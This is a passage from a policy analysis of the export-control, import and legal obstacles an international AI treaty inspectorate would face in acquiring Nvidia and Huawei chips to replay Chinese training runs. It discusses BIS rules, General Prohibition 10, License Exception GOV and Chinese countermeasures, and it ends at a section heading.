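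The performance limit is much harder to get around. Nvidia's B200 and B300 exceed it, with TPPs of 36,000 and 54,000, so license applications to export them to China still face a presumption of denial. The preamble also limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. An inspectorate in China that met every condition in the table could still get only H200-class chips.

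Even for the H200, a license does not guarantee delivery. Nvidia said on November 17, 2026 that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It did not explain why, but Beijing had been restricting H200 imports.

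## How does China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases affect inspection?

A US license lets an Nvidia chip leave the United States, but the Chinese government decides whether it may enter mainland China. Since 2025 Beijing has restricted these imports and steered companies toward domestic chips. The restrictions target commercial buyers, but they would also affect which machines inspectors could bring into China and which chips the inspectors would have to match.

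### From the H20 warnings to Nvidia's halt

The dispute began with the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power to comply with US limits. By October 2025, China's cyberspace authorities and state media had raised security alarms, and regulators had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance over their H20 purchases, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. The Financial Times had reported in September that officials ordered the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders. Customs teams then began checking shipments at major ports. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reportedly coordinated these checks, which soon covered all advanced semiconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all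 Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

After President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, China's economic planning agency and industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and for what purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials considered tying import permission to purchases of Chinese chips. Reuters reported in January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, with a reported limit of 75,000. But Nvidia had delivered none, and the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

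Beijing relented a little in the summer. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should favor Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, then understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

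About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, but Beijing had not approved large-volume imports.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping China licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products there in the previous quarter but included none in its new forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of these sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. He was back within 11 days, according to The Korea Times'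 *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His return could lead Nvidia to resume shipments, though Beijing's own limits would still apply.

### Published rules and informal guidance

The United States has published its licensing terms, but China's restrictions, as far as reporters have established, work mainly through meetings, guidance to companies and individual approvals. The strongest evidence for them is Nvidia's August 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because Nvidia could face legal penalties for a false statement there. The Korea Times reports that the filing described sales of some H200 products as "restricted" by the Chinese government.

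Other details are less certain. The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people, and the figure of 10,000 per company from one. CNA cites no published Chinese rule, and neither the planning agency nor the industry ministry answered Reuters' questions. The stockpile figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the Hopper sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Both figures could still be right if Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or had not yet recorded them.

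Chinese officials have said little in public about their import policy. On November 23 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced American chips. The ministry's spokesperson replied that China had already made its position on US export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

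An inspectorate therefore could not look up a rule to see whether its equipment could enter China. It also could not rely on past practice, because Beijing's reported position changed several times within a year. It would need a written commitment from the Chinese government, preferably in the treaty.

### Two permissions for the same machine

To install 164 H200s in Shanghai, an inspectorate would need an export license from BIS, import approval from China and a willing seller. The Chinese approvals reported so far went to technology companies that wanted chips for their own use. It is unclear which ministry would handle an application from inspectors.

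The quantity should not be a problem, because 164 chips are less than 2 percent of what a single large company reportedly received. China would also have signed the treaty and would have a reason to let the equipment in. Delay is a more realistic concern. The ten commercial buyers had US approval by May, but the first deliveries came in August. A three-month wait would be manageable for a permanent site but not for a team bringing its own machines to a short-notice inspection, and a long delay would give a developer time to prepare. Replacement chips would face the same border checks unless the inspectorate imported its spares at the start.

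BIS licensed the chips in the Hong Kong stockpile for particular Chinese buyers and normally refuses transfers within China, including Hong Kong, so the stockpile is a less convenient source than it looks. The same restriction is an obstacle to buying on the mainland's unofficial market, where an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in October. The 21 servers needed for 164 chips would cost about $19 million.

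The inspectorate might instead put its replay site in Hong Kong. Nvidia chips have reached the city without mainland import approval, so a site there might need only the US license. The city's power shortage would hardly matter at this scale, since 164 H200s at about 700 watts each draw roughly 115 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers and cooling. However, mainland developers would have to send their weights and training data to Hong Kong, which Beijing would have to allow.

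### Beijing's fear of hidden vulnerabilities

Chinese officials reportedly worry that H200s sold to Chinese companies contain hidden vulnerabilities. According to Engadget, they worry because the chips pass through US territory on their way to China. An inspectorate's H200s would take the same route.

Concern about tampered hardware would be stronger for a replay cluster than for an ordinary data center. The cluster would hold the weights, code and data of several competing Chinese developers, and a rival government might help to run it. Tampered hardware could leak these secrets. It could also alter the arithmetic so that the replay of an honestly reported run didn't match the original, making China appear to have broken the treaty.

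Keeping the cluster off outside networks, as Shavit proposes, would make leaks harder, but it would not prevent false results or protect data left on a machine that inspectors later took home. China could demand that all equipment stay in the country after use, but a US team might then lose its best argument for an export license, that the chips would be in China only temporarily.

Nvidia's efforts against smuggling could add to China's suspicion. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent chip smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Such a system presumably collects some information about where chips are or how their owners use them. China would want proof that nothing similar was running on the inspectors' machines.

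One safeguard would be to let China choose some of the chips at random and take them apart. Suppose the inspectorate imported 184 chips and China picked 20 to examine, leaving 164 for replay. If someone had altered every chip, all 20 would contain the change, but if someone had altered only one, China would have about an 11 percent chance of picking it. Even if China picked an altered chip, its examiners might miss a small change among tens of billions of transistors. Running the same segment on different machines and comparing the results would help expose a single faulty chip, but not a flaw that all the chips shared.

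China's policy suggests that it could accept some of this risk. The July guidance reportedly allowed H200s for training, where the chips handle a developer's most valuable weights. China would be unlikely to allow that use if it were convinced that the chips leaked secrets. Officials also want to reduce dependence on American technology, but a few hundred inspection chips would not affect that goal. The security objection therefore looks negotiable, although China could still raise it whenever it wanted to delay an inspection.

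### What Chinese developers train on

The leading Chinese labs have kept building their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, especially in the intensive early stages of training, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Many labs used Nvidia chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Others had access to clusters in China built with smuggled chips, including some from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

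The main reported exception is DeepSeek, which has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the project. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. If the training succeeds, other labs will have more reason to follow. A replay site with only Nvidia chips would then have matching hardware for fewer Chinese runs.

Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Inspectors could use such patterns to check a developer's declaration of its hardware. But a developer that had trained on smuggled chips would have a strong reason to misreport its hardware or not declare the run at all. Even if it declared the chips honestly, inspectors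 in China would still need Blackwell chips, and BIS normally refuses licenses for them.

The US rule of November 2026 could speed up the move to domestic chips by closing off much of the rented capacity abroad. It would also remove some of the runs whose hardware inspectors could most easily match. An inspectorate in Vienna can probably buy Blackwell chips without a license, so it could replay a Chinese run that had used the same chips in Malaysia. If the developer moved its next run to Ascend chips at home, the Vienna cluster would no longer have matching hardware.

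If inspectors could exactly replay Nvidia runs but not Ascend runs, developers would know this in advance, and one that wanted to hide forbidden work could run it on Ascend chips. Nvidia's share of Chinese computing power therefore probably overstates the protection an Nvidia-only site would provide.

### How much of China's fleet is Nvidia?

That share is still large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown by chip type. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, found by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The table covers chips in China and leaves out about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese users could access abroad. It counts all smuggled chips as Nvidia's, though a few may be from other makers.

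| Chips in China | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800, bought legally | 319,000 | 101,000 | 6% |
| Nvidia H800, bought legally | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% |
| Nvidia H20, bought legally | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, mainly H100, H200 and Blackwell | Not given | 452,000 | 25% |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 | 1% |
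| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 11% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 27% |
| Other Chinese makers | About 1.2 million | 204,000 | 11% |

On these figures, Nvidia and Chinese makers each account for about half of the computing power in China. The number of smuggled chips is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the other rows are unchanged, Nvidia's share would be 54 percent at the median and between 44 and 69 percent across the range.

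Training probably depends on Nvidia more than these shares suggest, given how the leading labs work. The H20 is better suited to inference than to training, and Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speed.

About a fifth of the computing power is in the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An inspectorate outside China might struggle to find these chips, and none of the replay experiments described earlier tested whether standard chips could replace them. An H800 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but slower connections to other chips, so their results might match for work done within one chip but differ when many chips combine their outputs. The H20 is so much slower that Nvidia's libraries might select different routines for it.

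Purchases in 2026 are shifting the balance toward domestic chips. According to Park's *The Great Decoupling*, the research firm Bernstein projected that Huawei would have about 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip that year. If each performed like a 910C and nothing else changed, Chinese chips' share of the fleet would rise to about 62 percent and Nvidia's would fall to 37 percent.

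Huawei's limited output will slow the change. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the company will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies still want American hardware. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with US rules. If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, Nvidia's share in the same calculation would return to about 50 percent.

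## What stands between inspectors and Chinese AI chips?

To replay a run on Huawei's Ascend chips, an inspectorate would need Ascend chips of its own. US law could be an obstacle even if a Chinese company sold the chips and they never entered the United States, because BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone who uses advanced Chinese-designed AI chips risks violating the EAR. China could also require an export license, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for its Chinese customers.

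### General Prohibition 10

The US warning relies on General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from dealing in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it, or is about to. Dealing includes buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing the item. The enforcement rules in BIS's *Part 764* also forbid negotiations to facilitate any of these.

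A buyer doesn't have to be certain of the violation. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is meant to create that awareness. It argues as follows:

1. Chinese companies likely designed their advanced AI chips with US software or technology, or had them made on equipment derived from it. The foreign direct product rule would then make the chips subject to the EAR.
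2. The designer would have needed a US license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could also have required a license.
3. Unless the companies obtained these licenses, they likely violated the EAR in making the chips. Anyone who now uses the chips is on notice of this.

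BIS had used the same approach against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown there without US permission, so that no company could service one and claim not to have known. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, regards the chip guidance as an extension of that approach. Unlike the aircraft list, which identified individual planes, the guidance presumes a violation for a whole class of chips.

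The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It covers any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, as well as boards and servers that contain such chips. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is probably covered too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, it performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 8,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

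Before doing anything with such a chip, a buyer should confirm with the supplier that the US authorized both the transfer of the design to the factory and the return of the finished chips. Huawei is unlikely to have records of such authorizations for an inspectorate to check.

The warning still appears to be in effect. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) includes it among BIS's AI measures, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of general prohibition 10* shows no event after the warning's adoption.

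### Does the allowance for technical analysis cover replay?

BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains one of these chips "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation", such as destructive testing. The purpose must be to determine the technical capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit).

Continuous replay would not fit this description, because inspectors would use hundreds of connected chips for months to check a developer's declaration, and they would already know what the chips could do. The promise is also just enforcement policy. It does not make the purchase lawful, and BIS could withdraw it.

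The allowance might cover a smaller project, such as emulating Ascend chips on ordinary processors. The inspectorate would need to measure a few real chips, and it could try to justify buying them as technical analysis. BIS might object that the measurements served a larger purpose than evaluating the chip, so the inspectorate should ask BIS in advance.

The prohibition could also affect companies that never handle an Ascend chip. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that supplying any item for a server containing one of these chips would be a problem. They also said that updating software that supports the chip would count as servicing it. He finds the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier of a network card is arguably not using or servicing the chip. But a replay cluster needs network cards, storage and host computers, and cautious suppliers might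 refuse to sell them.

### How BIS could give permission

The inspectorate would need specific permission under section 764.5(g) of the EAR, because a license exception cannot lift General Prohibition Ten. Under BIS's *Part 740*, exceptions can lift only General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight. Section 764.5(g) lets any person report a violation and ask BIS for permission to deal with the item anyway. If BIS agrees, the approved activities no longer count as violations.

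The procedure suits a company that has discovered a mistake in its own exports. The request must describe when and how the violation occurred and identify the parties, but an inspectorate would not know the history of Huawei's chips or whether anyone had broken the law. An international body with China as a member would also have to tell the US government in writing that a leading Chinese company had probably violated US law, and China might well object to that.

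BIS has used a less awkward method before. After the US embargo on Libya ended in 2004, many businesses there still had illegally exported equipment. BIS let people work with the less sensitive items without a license if they reported within 90 days what they knew of each item's history. It reviewed requests for other equipment case by case and favored civilian uses. A similar rule for Ascend systems held by an inspectorate would avoid a separate accusation for each purchase.

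### Does China control exports of AI chips?

China has its own export control law and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On November 30, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration announced that they would add certain legged robots to the list on December 29. Exporters will then need a license to ship them, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

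The list uses technical thresholds. The controls cover a legged robot if, for example, it weighs at least 80 kilograms with batteries or can move at 20 kilometers per hour, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). They also cover related software and technology. Beijing could control AI chips in the same way, with a threshold for computing speed.

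The robot announcement does not name AI accelerators. Before ordering an Ascend system, an inspectorate would need the ministry to confirm in writing whether any existing entry applied, including any for high-performance computers. The export control law also lets the government require a license for unlisted goods on security grounds. Because the exporter applies for the license, the inspectorate would depend on Huawei to do so. The inspectorate would probably also have to state who would use the system and for what purpose.

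The ministry has said it will approve robot export applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). A treaty could commit China to do the same for inspection equipment. Beijing might still hesitate to send a complete system to a place where American staff could study its design.

### Scarcity and foreign sales

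Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand and had no plan for a full international expansion. It did supply limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, which he did not name.

The shortage had already raised prices by May, when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that the price of the Ascend 950PR had risen by about 20 percent and that the 750,000 units planned for the year would probably fall short of demand. An order for 384 chips would be about 0.05 percent of that output. Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 systems, each combining hundreds of chips, to over 370 customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. One more system would be a small addition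 if Beijing wanted Huawei to supply it. Without Beijing's support, the inspectorate would be competing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for chips.

Few sales outside China are confirmed. Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026) reported that in June the company was only considering that region. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described Huawei as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Xu's remark is the best evidence that some hardware has gone abroad, but it doesn't name a buyer whose experience could guide an inspectorate.

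Foreign customers can now rent the chips through Huawei Cloud, which opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to them on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). An inspectorate that rented would not need to buy the chips and might not need a Chinese export license, but it would still be subject to General Prohibition 10, which covers use as well as ownership. Huawei would also be running the machines used to check Chinese developers, so the other treaty parties would have little reason to trust the results.

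### Beijing's countermeasures

The day after the US rule of November 16, 2026 on remote access to AI chips, China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported a similar warning from the Foreign Ministry.

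Neither ministry said what the measures would be. The Tom's Hardware article *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* points to minerals as one possibility. China has suspended its restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until November 2027, and a truce over rare earths expires on January 10, 2027.

The robot controls came two weeks after the threat, but they may not be the promised response. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) presents them as retaliation for July's US restrictions on foreign robots. The Commerce Ministry justified them by citing the robots' military uses.

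An earlier round of countermeasures is more relevant to inspectors. In August 2026 China barred six US entities from doing business or cooperating with anyone in China, saying they had supported "illegal US sanctions" related to Xinjiang. The same day it suspended the follow-up factory inspections that US certification agencies carried out for Chinese certification bodies, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). A treaty inspectorate that relied on American contractors could lose them in the same way during a dispute unrelated to AI.

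### Conflicting duties

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Those harmed can sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who implemented the US restrictions on Ascend chips might be violating the law.

Suppose an inspectorate hires an engineering company with offices in California and Shanghai to maintain its Ascend cluster. If the company does the work without BIS's permission, it risks US penalties, which for a willful violation include a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. If the company refuses and cites the US guidance, Huawei could claim that the company is enforcing a discriminatory measure, and Beijing could bar it from doing business in China.

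The inspectorate would face a milder version of the problem. If it used only Nvidia chips because its lawyers feared General Prohibition 10, China could argue that a body meant to be impartial was applying US sanctions. Treaty immunity might protect the inspectorate from lawsuits, but not necessarily its contractors. Permission from BIS would remove most of the conflict, since nobody would then have to refuse the work.

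### A worked case: one Ascend system for Vienna

Suppose an international inspectorate in Vienna, with some American staff, wants to buy a CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The treaty is in force, but neither government has changed its export rules. By ChinaTalk's figures, the system matches the peak 8-bit speed of about 295 H100s. Under the assumptions of the earlier chip count, it could replay 1 percent of a run that used 38,400 chips of the same type in the time the full run took.

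| Activity | Permission | Who grants it | Is it needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating, buying, storing and using the system | Permission under section 764.5(g) | BIS's Office of Exporter Services, in consultation with its Office of Export Enforcement | Yes, on BIS's reading of the law |
| Shipping the system from China to Austria | US reexport license | BIS | Possibly, because Huawei is on the Entity List; Austria as a destination probably would not require one |
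| Exporting the system from China | Chinese export license | Ministry of Commerce, on Huawei's application | Depends on the control list and any special order |
| Bringing the system into Austria | Customs clearance and any import approval | Austrian authorities | Clearance yes, unless the organization's agreement with Austria waives it |
| Having American staff rerun Chinese training | Written confirmation that replay is not prohibited "support" | BIS | Advisable |
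| Repairs, updates and spare parts | BIS permission that covers the work and the contractors; possibly more Chinese licenses | BIS and the Ministry of Commerce | Yes for BIS, on its broad reading |

The inspectorate should get BIS's permission first, because even discussing a price with Huawei could count as a forbidden negotiation. The request should cover the whole life of the system, including disposal, so the inspectorate does not need to return to BIS whenever a part fails.

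BIS's policy on training models for Chinese companies raises the question about American staff. According to Mondaq, US persons may violate the EAR if they support such training in any way while knowing that it will serve weapons programs or military intelligence. Inspectors might learn of such a use from a declared run, and if BIS treated replaying the run as support, the individual employees would bear the legal risk.

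Keeping Americans off the project would not remove the main obstacle, because BIS rules apply the prohibition to non-US parties too, and its guidance addresses people "in the United States and abroad". BIS would have difficulty prosecuting an Austrian engineer in Vienna, but it could deny the inspectorate access to US-controlled goods. If the inspectorate acquired an Ascend cluster, it might therefore lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

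## Do existing US exceptions for inspectors cover AI chips?

License Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the EAR, already lets US exporters supply the international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates without an individual license for each shipment. A new AI inspectorate could not use those provisions. Judging by its wording, the part of GOV that covers US government programs might apply, but a US agency would then control the inspectorate's supply of chips.

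### The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

Paragraph (a) of eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets exporters send goods or software to the IAEA in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo, or to Euratom, the European nuclear organization, in Luxembourg. Inspectors may then take them to any country for safeguards work, which means checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They must keep control of the equipment and return it when they no longer need it.

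This arrangement would suit replay, because an AI inspectorate could keep 164 chips in Vienna, take them to Shanghai for an inspection and bring them back without asking BIS for permission each time. But the paragraph applies only to the bodies it lists, which do not include a new inspectorate. Making the AI inspectorate a department of the IAEA would not help, because the equipment must be for nuclear safeguards.

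Paragraph (d) makes a similar exception for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which must keep "effective control" of what it receives. Unlike paragraph (a), it also covers technology. Exporters may release controlled technology to train the OPCW's inspectors, and foreign members of an inspection team may see American equipment and discuss it with its owners. An AI inspectorate with Chinese staff would want the same protection, since technical help from Nvidia could otherwise count as an export to China.

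Both paragraphs also limit who may use the most powerful computers. Nationals of Group E:1 countries, which the United States regards as supporters of terrorism, need BIS's permission to use computers whose speed has been raised above a set limit by US-supplied processors. China is not in that group, and it belongs to both the IAEA and the OPCW. BIS has therefore accepted that Chinese employees of an international inspectorate may use American computing equipment, at least for nuclear and chemical inspections.

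### Cooperating governments

Paragraph (c) covers NATO agencies and "cooperating governments", meaning the governments of Group A:1 countries, Singapore and Taiwan. A civil international organization qualifies only if every member is a cooperating government. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not, because some of their members are not cooperating governments.

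China is outside it too, so an inspectorate that included China could not use the paragraph. A body made up only of US allies could use it, but China would have little reason to let that body inspect Chinese companies. The paragraph's main provision also limits the goods to official use within the territory of cooperating governments.

It might help in Singapore, where the November 2026 rule began requiring a license for AI chips. A Singaporean government agency hosting a replay cluster could argue that the chips were for its own official use. That argument would fail if BIS has restricted exceptions for Singapore as it has for China, or if one of the paragraph's exclusions applied.

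### The special limit on AI chips

Section 740.2 of the EAR lists situations in which exporters cannot use license exceptions. Its subparagraph (a)(9)(ii) deals with AI chips. In the July 2026 text in the eCFR, it applies when both of these conditions hold:

1. The item is in entry 3A090 or 4A090, is one of the ".z" products that contain such chips, or is related software or technology.
2. The item is going to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6, or to an entity covered by the headquarters rule.

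The exporter may then use only a short list of exceptions. The list includes GOV, but only paragraph (b), which covers US government programs.

The limit overrides the IAEA's freedom to take equipment anywhere. Suppose the IAEA wanted to use an H200 server at a Chinese nuclear plant to analyze video from IAEA surveillance cameras. The server would be used for nuclear safeguards and stay under the IAEA's control, but paragraph (a) would not authorize the shipment because the server is a 4A090 item going to a D:5 country. The OPCW would face the same obstacle at a Chinese chemical plant. To let an AI inspectorate take its chips into China, BIS would therefore have to change section 740.2 as well as add the inspectorate's name to paragraph (a) or (d).

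### American inspectors

Paragraph (b) is the most useful part for a US national team. Under (b)(2)(ii), a US department or agency may export items "solely for its official use", or to carry out certain programs with foreign governments or international organizations. Checking a treaty partner's declared training run would be official work, so American inspectors could probably take chips into China without a license, even though the exception for temporary exports does not cover them.

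US inspectors shipping chips under an exception would not be limited to H200-class chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews license applications, and a shipment under an exception needs no application. The rule's performance ceiling, 50 percent cap and laboratory test therefore would not apply. A US team could bring the Blackwell chips needed to replay a Chinese run that used smuggled Blackwell hardware, but it would still need China's permission to import them.

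Nvidia engineers could take part under contract if they gave technical support and worked either in a US government facility or under the direct supervision of a US government employee. The definition of a US agency includes missions, so the cluster could be in the US embassy in Beijing, though Chinese developers would be unlikely to want to load their model weights there.

Paragraph (b)(2)(ii) does not override other laws. If Congress banned exports of certain chips to China, the provision would not authorize the team to take them there. A US agency also cannot use the provision to forward goods for someone else as a convenience, so the State Department could not ship an international inspectorate's servers in its own name.

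China might also insist on taking some of the chips apart to check for tampering. A separate provision, (b)(2)(iii)(E), lets contractors take government-owned equipment abroad, but only if no foreign person receives it. Handing 20 chips to Chinese examiners would break that condition. The team would do better to ship the chips under (b)(2)(ii) as part of a joint program with China, and to write the examination into the program's terms.

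### Supplying an international inspectorate

An international body would more likely depend on (b)(2)(iii)(B), which covers goods that private companies supply for a US government program with a foreign government or international organization. The program must be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". In addition:

- The agreement is in force, or the arrangement is in operation.
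- The head of the responsible US agency, or a designee, authorizes the exporter in writing to use the exception. The authorization states which items the exporter may ship, who will receive and use them, and any restrictions.
- The exporter has a contract with a US agency to provide the items.
- The items are not controlled for reasons of chemical or biological weapons.

AI chips should pass the last test easily, because BIS controls them mainly for "regional stability". An AI treaty could probably satisfy the first test. Since an "arrangement" can qualify, even a less formal US-Chinese understanding might be enough, provided that US law authorized it. But unless the two sides had already started an interim arrangement, the inspectorate could not stock up on chips before the treaty took effect, so they would arrive too late for any inspections required on its first day.

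The phrase about presidential control is harder to apply. The President could control American participation in a treaty, including its funding and the supply of equipment, but not an independent inspectorate's findings. GOV does not define the phrase, but BIS has determined that NASA's agreements under the Space Act meet the test. A similar determination for an AI treaty would remove the doubt.

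The contract requirement would change how the inspectorate bought its equipment. If it ordered 164 H200s for Shanghai directly from Nvidia, the sale would not qualify, even with a letter from the US government. A US agency would have to be party to a contract for the chips. Suppose the President made the Department of Energy responsible for supplying the inspectorate. The purchase might then go as follows:

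1. The inspectorate tells the department which chips, servers and spares it needs.
2. The department contracts with a supplier to deliver them to Shanghai.
3. The Secretary of Energy signs an authorization that names the inspectorate as the user and lists the equipment.
4. The supplier files an electronic export record that cites License Exception GOV, and ships the equipment.
5. When the inspectorate wants to sell the chips or transfer them to someone else, it obtains any further US authorization required. It needs none for chips that someone has already destroyed.

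The same conditions apply to later moves. If the inspectorate wanted to send its own chips from Vienna to Shanghai, it would be the reexporter, so it would itself need the written authorization and a contract with a US agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* explains that an exception that authorizes reexports also authorizes transfers within a country if they meet the same terms. Moving the chips from Shanghai to Shenzhen would therefore not need a separate exception, but if the written authorization named particular sites, Shenzhen would have to be one of them.

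As worded, the provision could also allow exports to a Chinese national inspection team, because it covers programs with foreign governments and does not exclude China. A US agency would then have to arrange for Nvidia to supply Chinese government inspectors, which would be politically hard in Washington, even for a few hundred chips.

### May the inspectorate receive the goods at all?

Read literally, GOV's scope paragraph, (b)(1), would also prevent a supplier from delivering chips to an AI inspectorate under any part of paragraph (b). Its definition of the US government agencies that can benefit excludes international organizations in which the United States takes part, such as the Organization of American States. It also bars exporters from shipping to such organizations, except for the personal needs of US representatives there.

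But (b)(2)(iii)(B) expressly supports programs with international organizations and requires the authorization to name the goods' recipients and users. That provision would lose much of its purpose if the partner organization could never receive goods. The two provisions fit together better if (b)(1) means only that an international organization does not count as a US agency. A supplier could then ship to the organization when a more specific provision allowed it.

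A cautious exporter would still want BIS to confirm this reading in writing. If BIS disagreed, a US agency could remain the owner and official recipient of the chips and let the inspectorate use them. This would satisfy the literal wording of (b)(1), but one of the two main treaty parties would own the chips in a cluster that is meant to be neutral.

### Less demanding provisions

Two other parts of paragraph (b) have fewer conditions. Under (b)(2)(iv), an exporter may ship items on an official written request or directive from the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy, and no treaty or contract is required. The Department of Energy would be the better choice for inspections, since China would object to a Pentagon order. The Department of Energy's national laboratories are already allowed to ship equipment to the IAEA under paragraph (a) when that department or the State Department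 directs it.

The other, (b)(2)(vii), covers "microelectronics items" that a company exports to fulfill a contract with a US agency, if the contract provides for the export. GOV does not define "microelectronics items". An H200 plainly qualifies, but a complete server with its power supplies, storage and network equipment may not. An inspectorate could ask for only the accelerator boards and buy the other parts elsewhere, but it would have to show that its assembled machines matched the developer's.

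Neither provision is clearly exempt from the restriction in (b)(1) on shipments to international organizations. Both are also so broad that an exporter could not point to a detailed authorization if a later administration, or Congress, questioned why it had sent advanced chips to China. For a permanent supply, meeting the stricter conditions of (b)(2)(iii)(B) would give the supplier better evidence that it had acted lawfully.

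### What US control would do to neutrality

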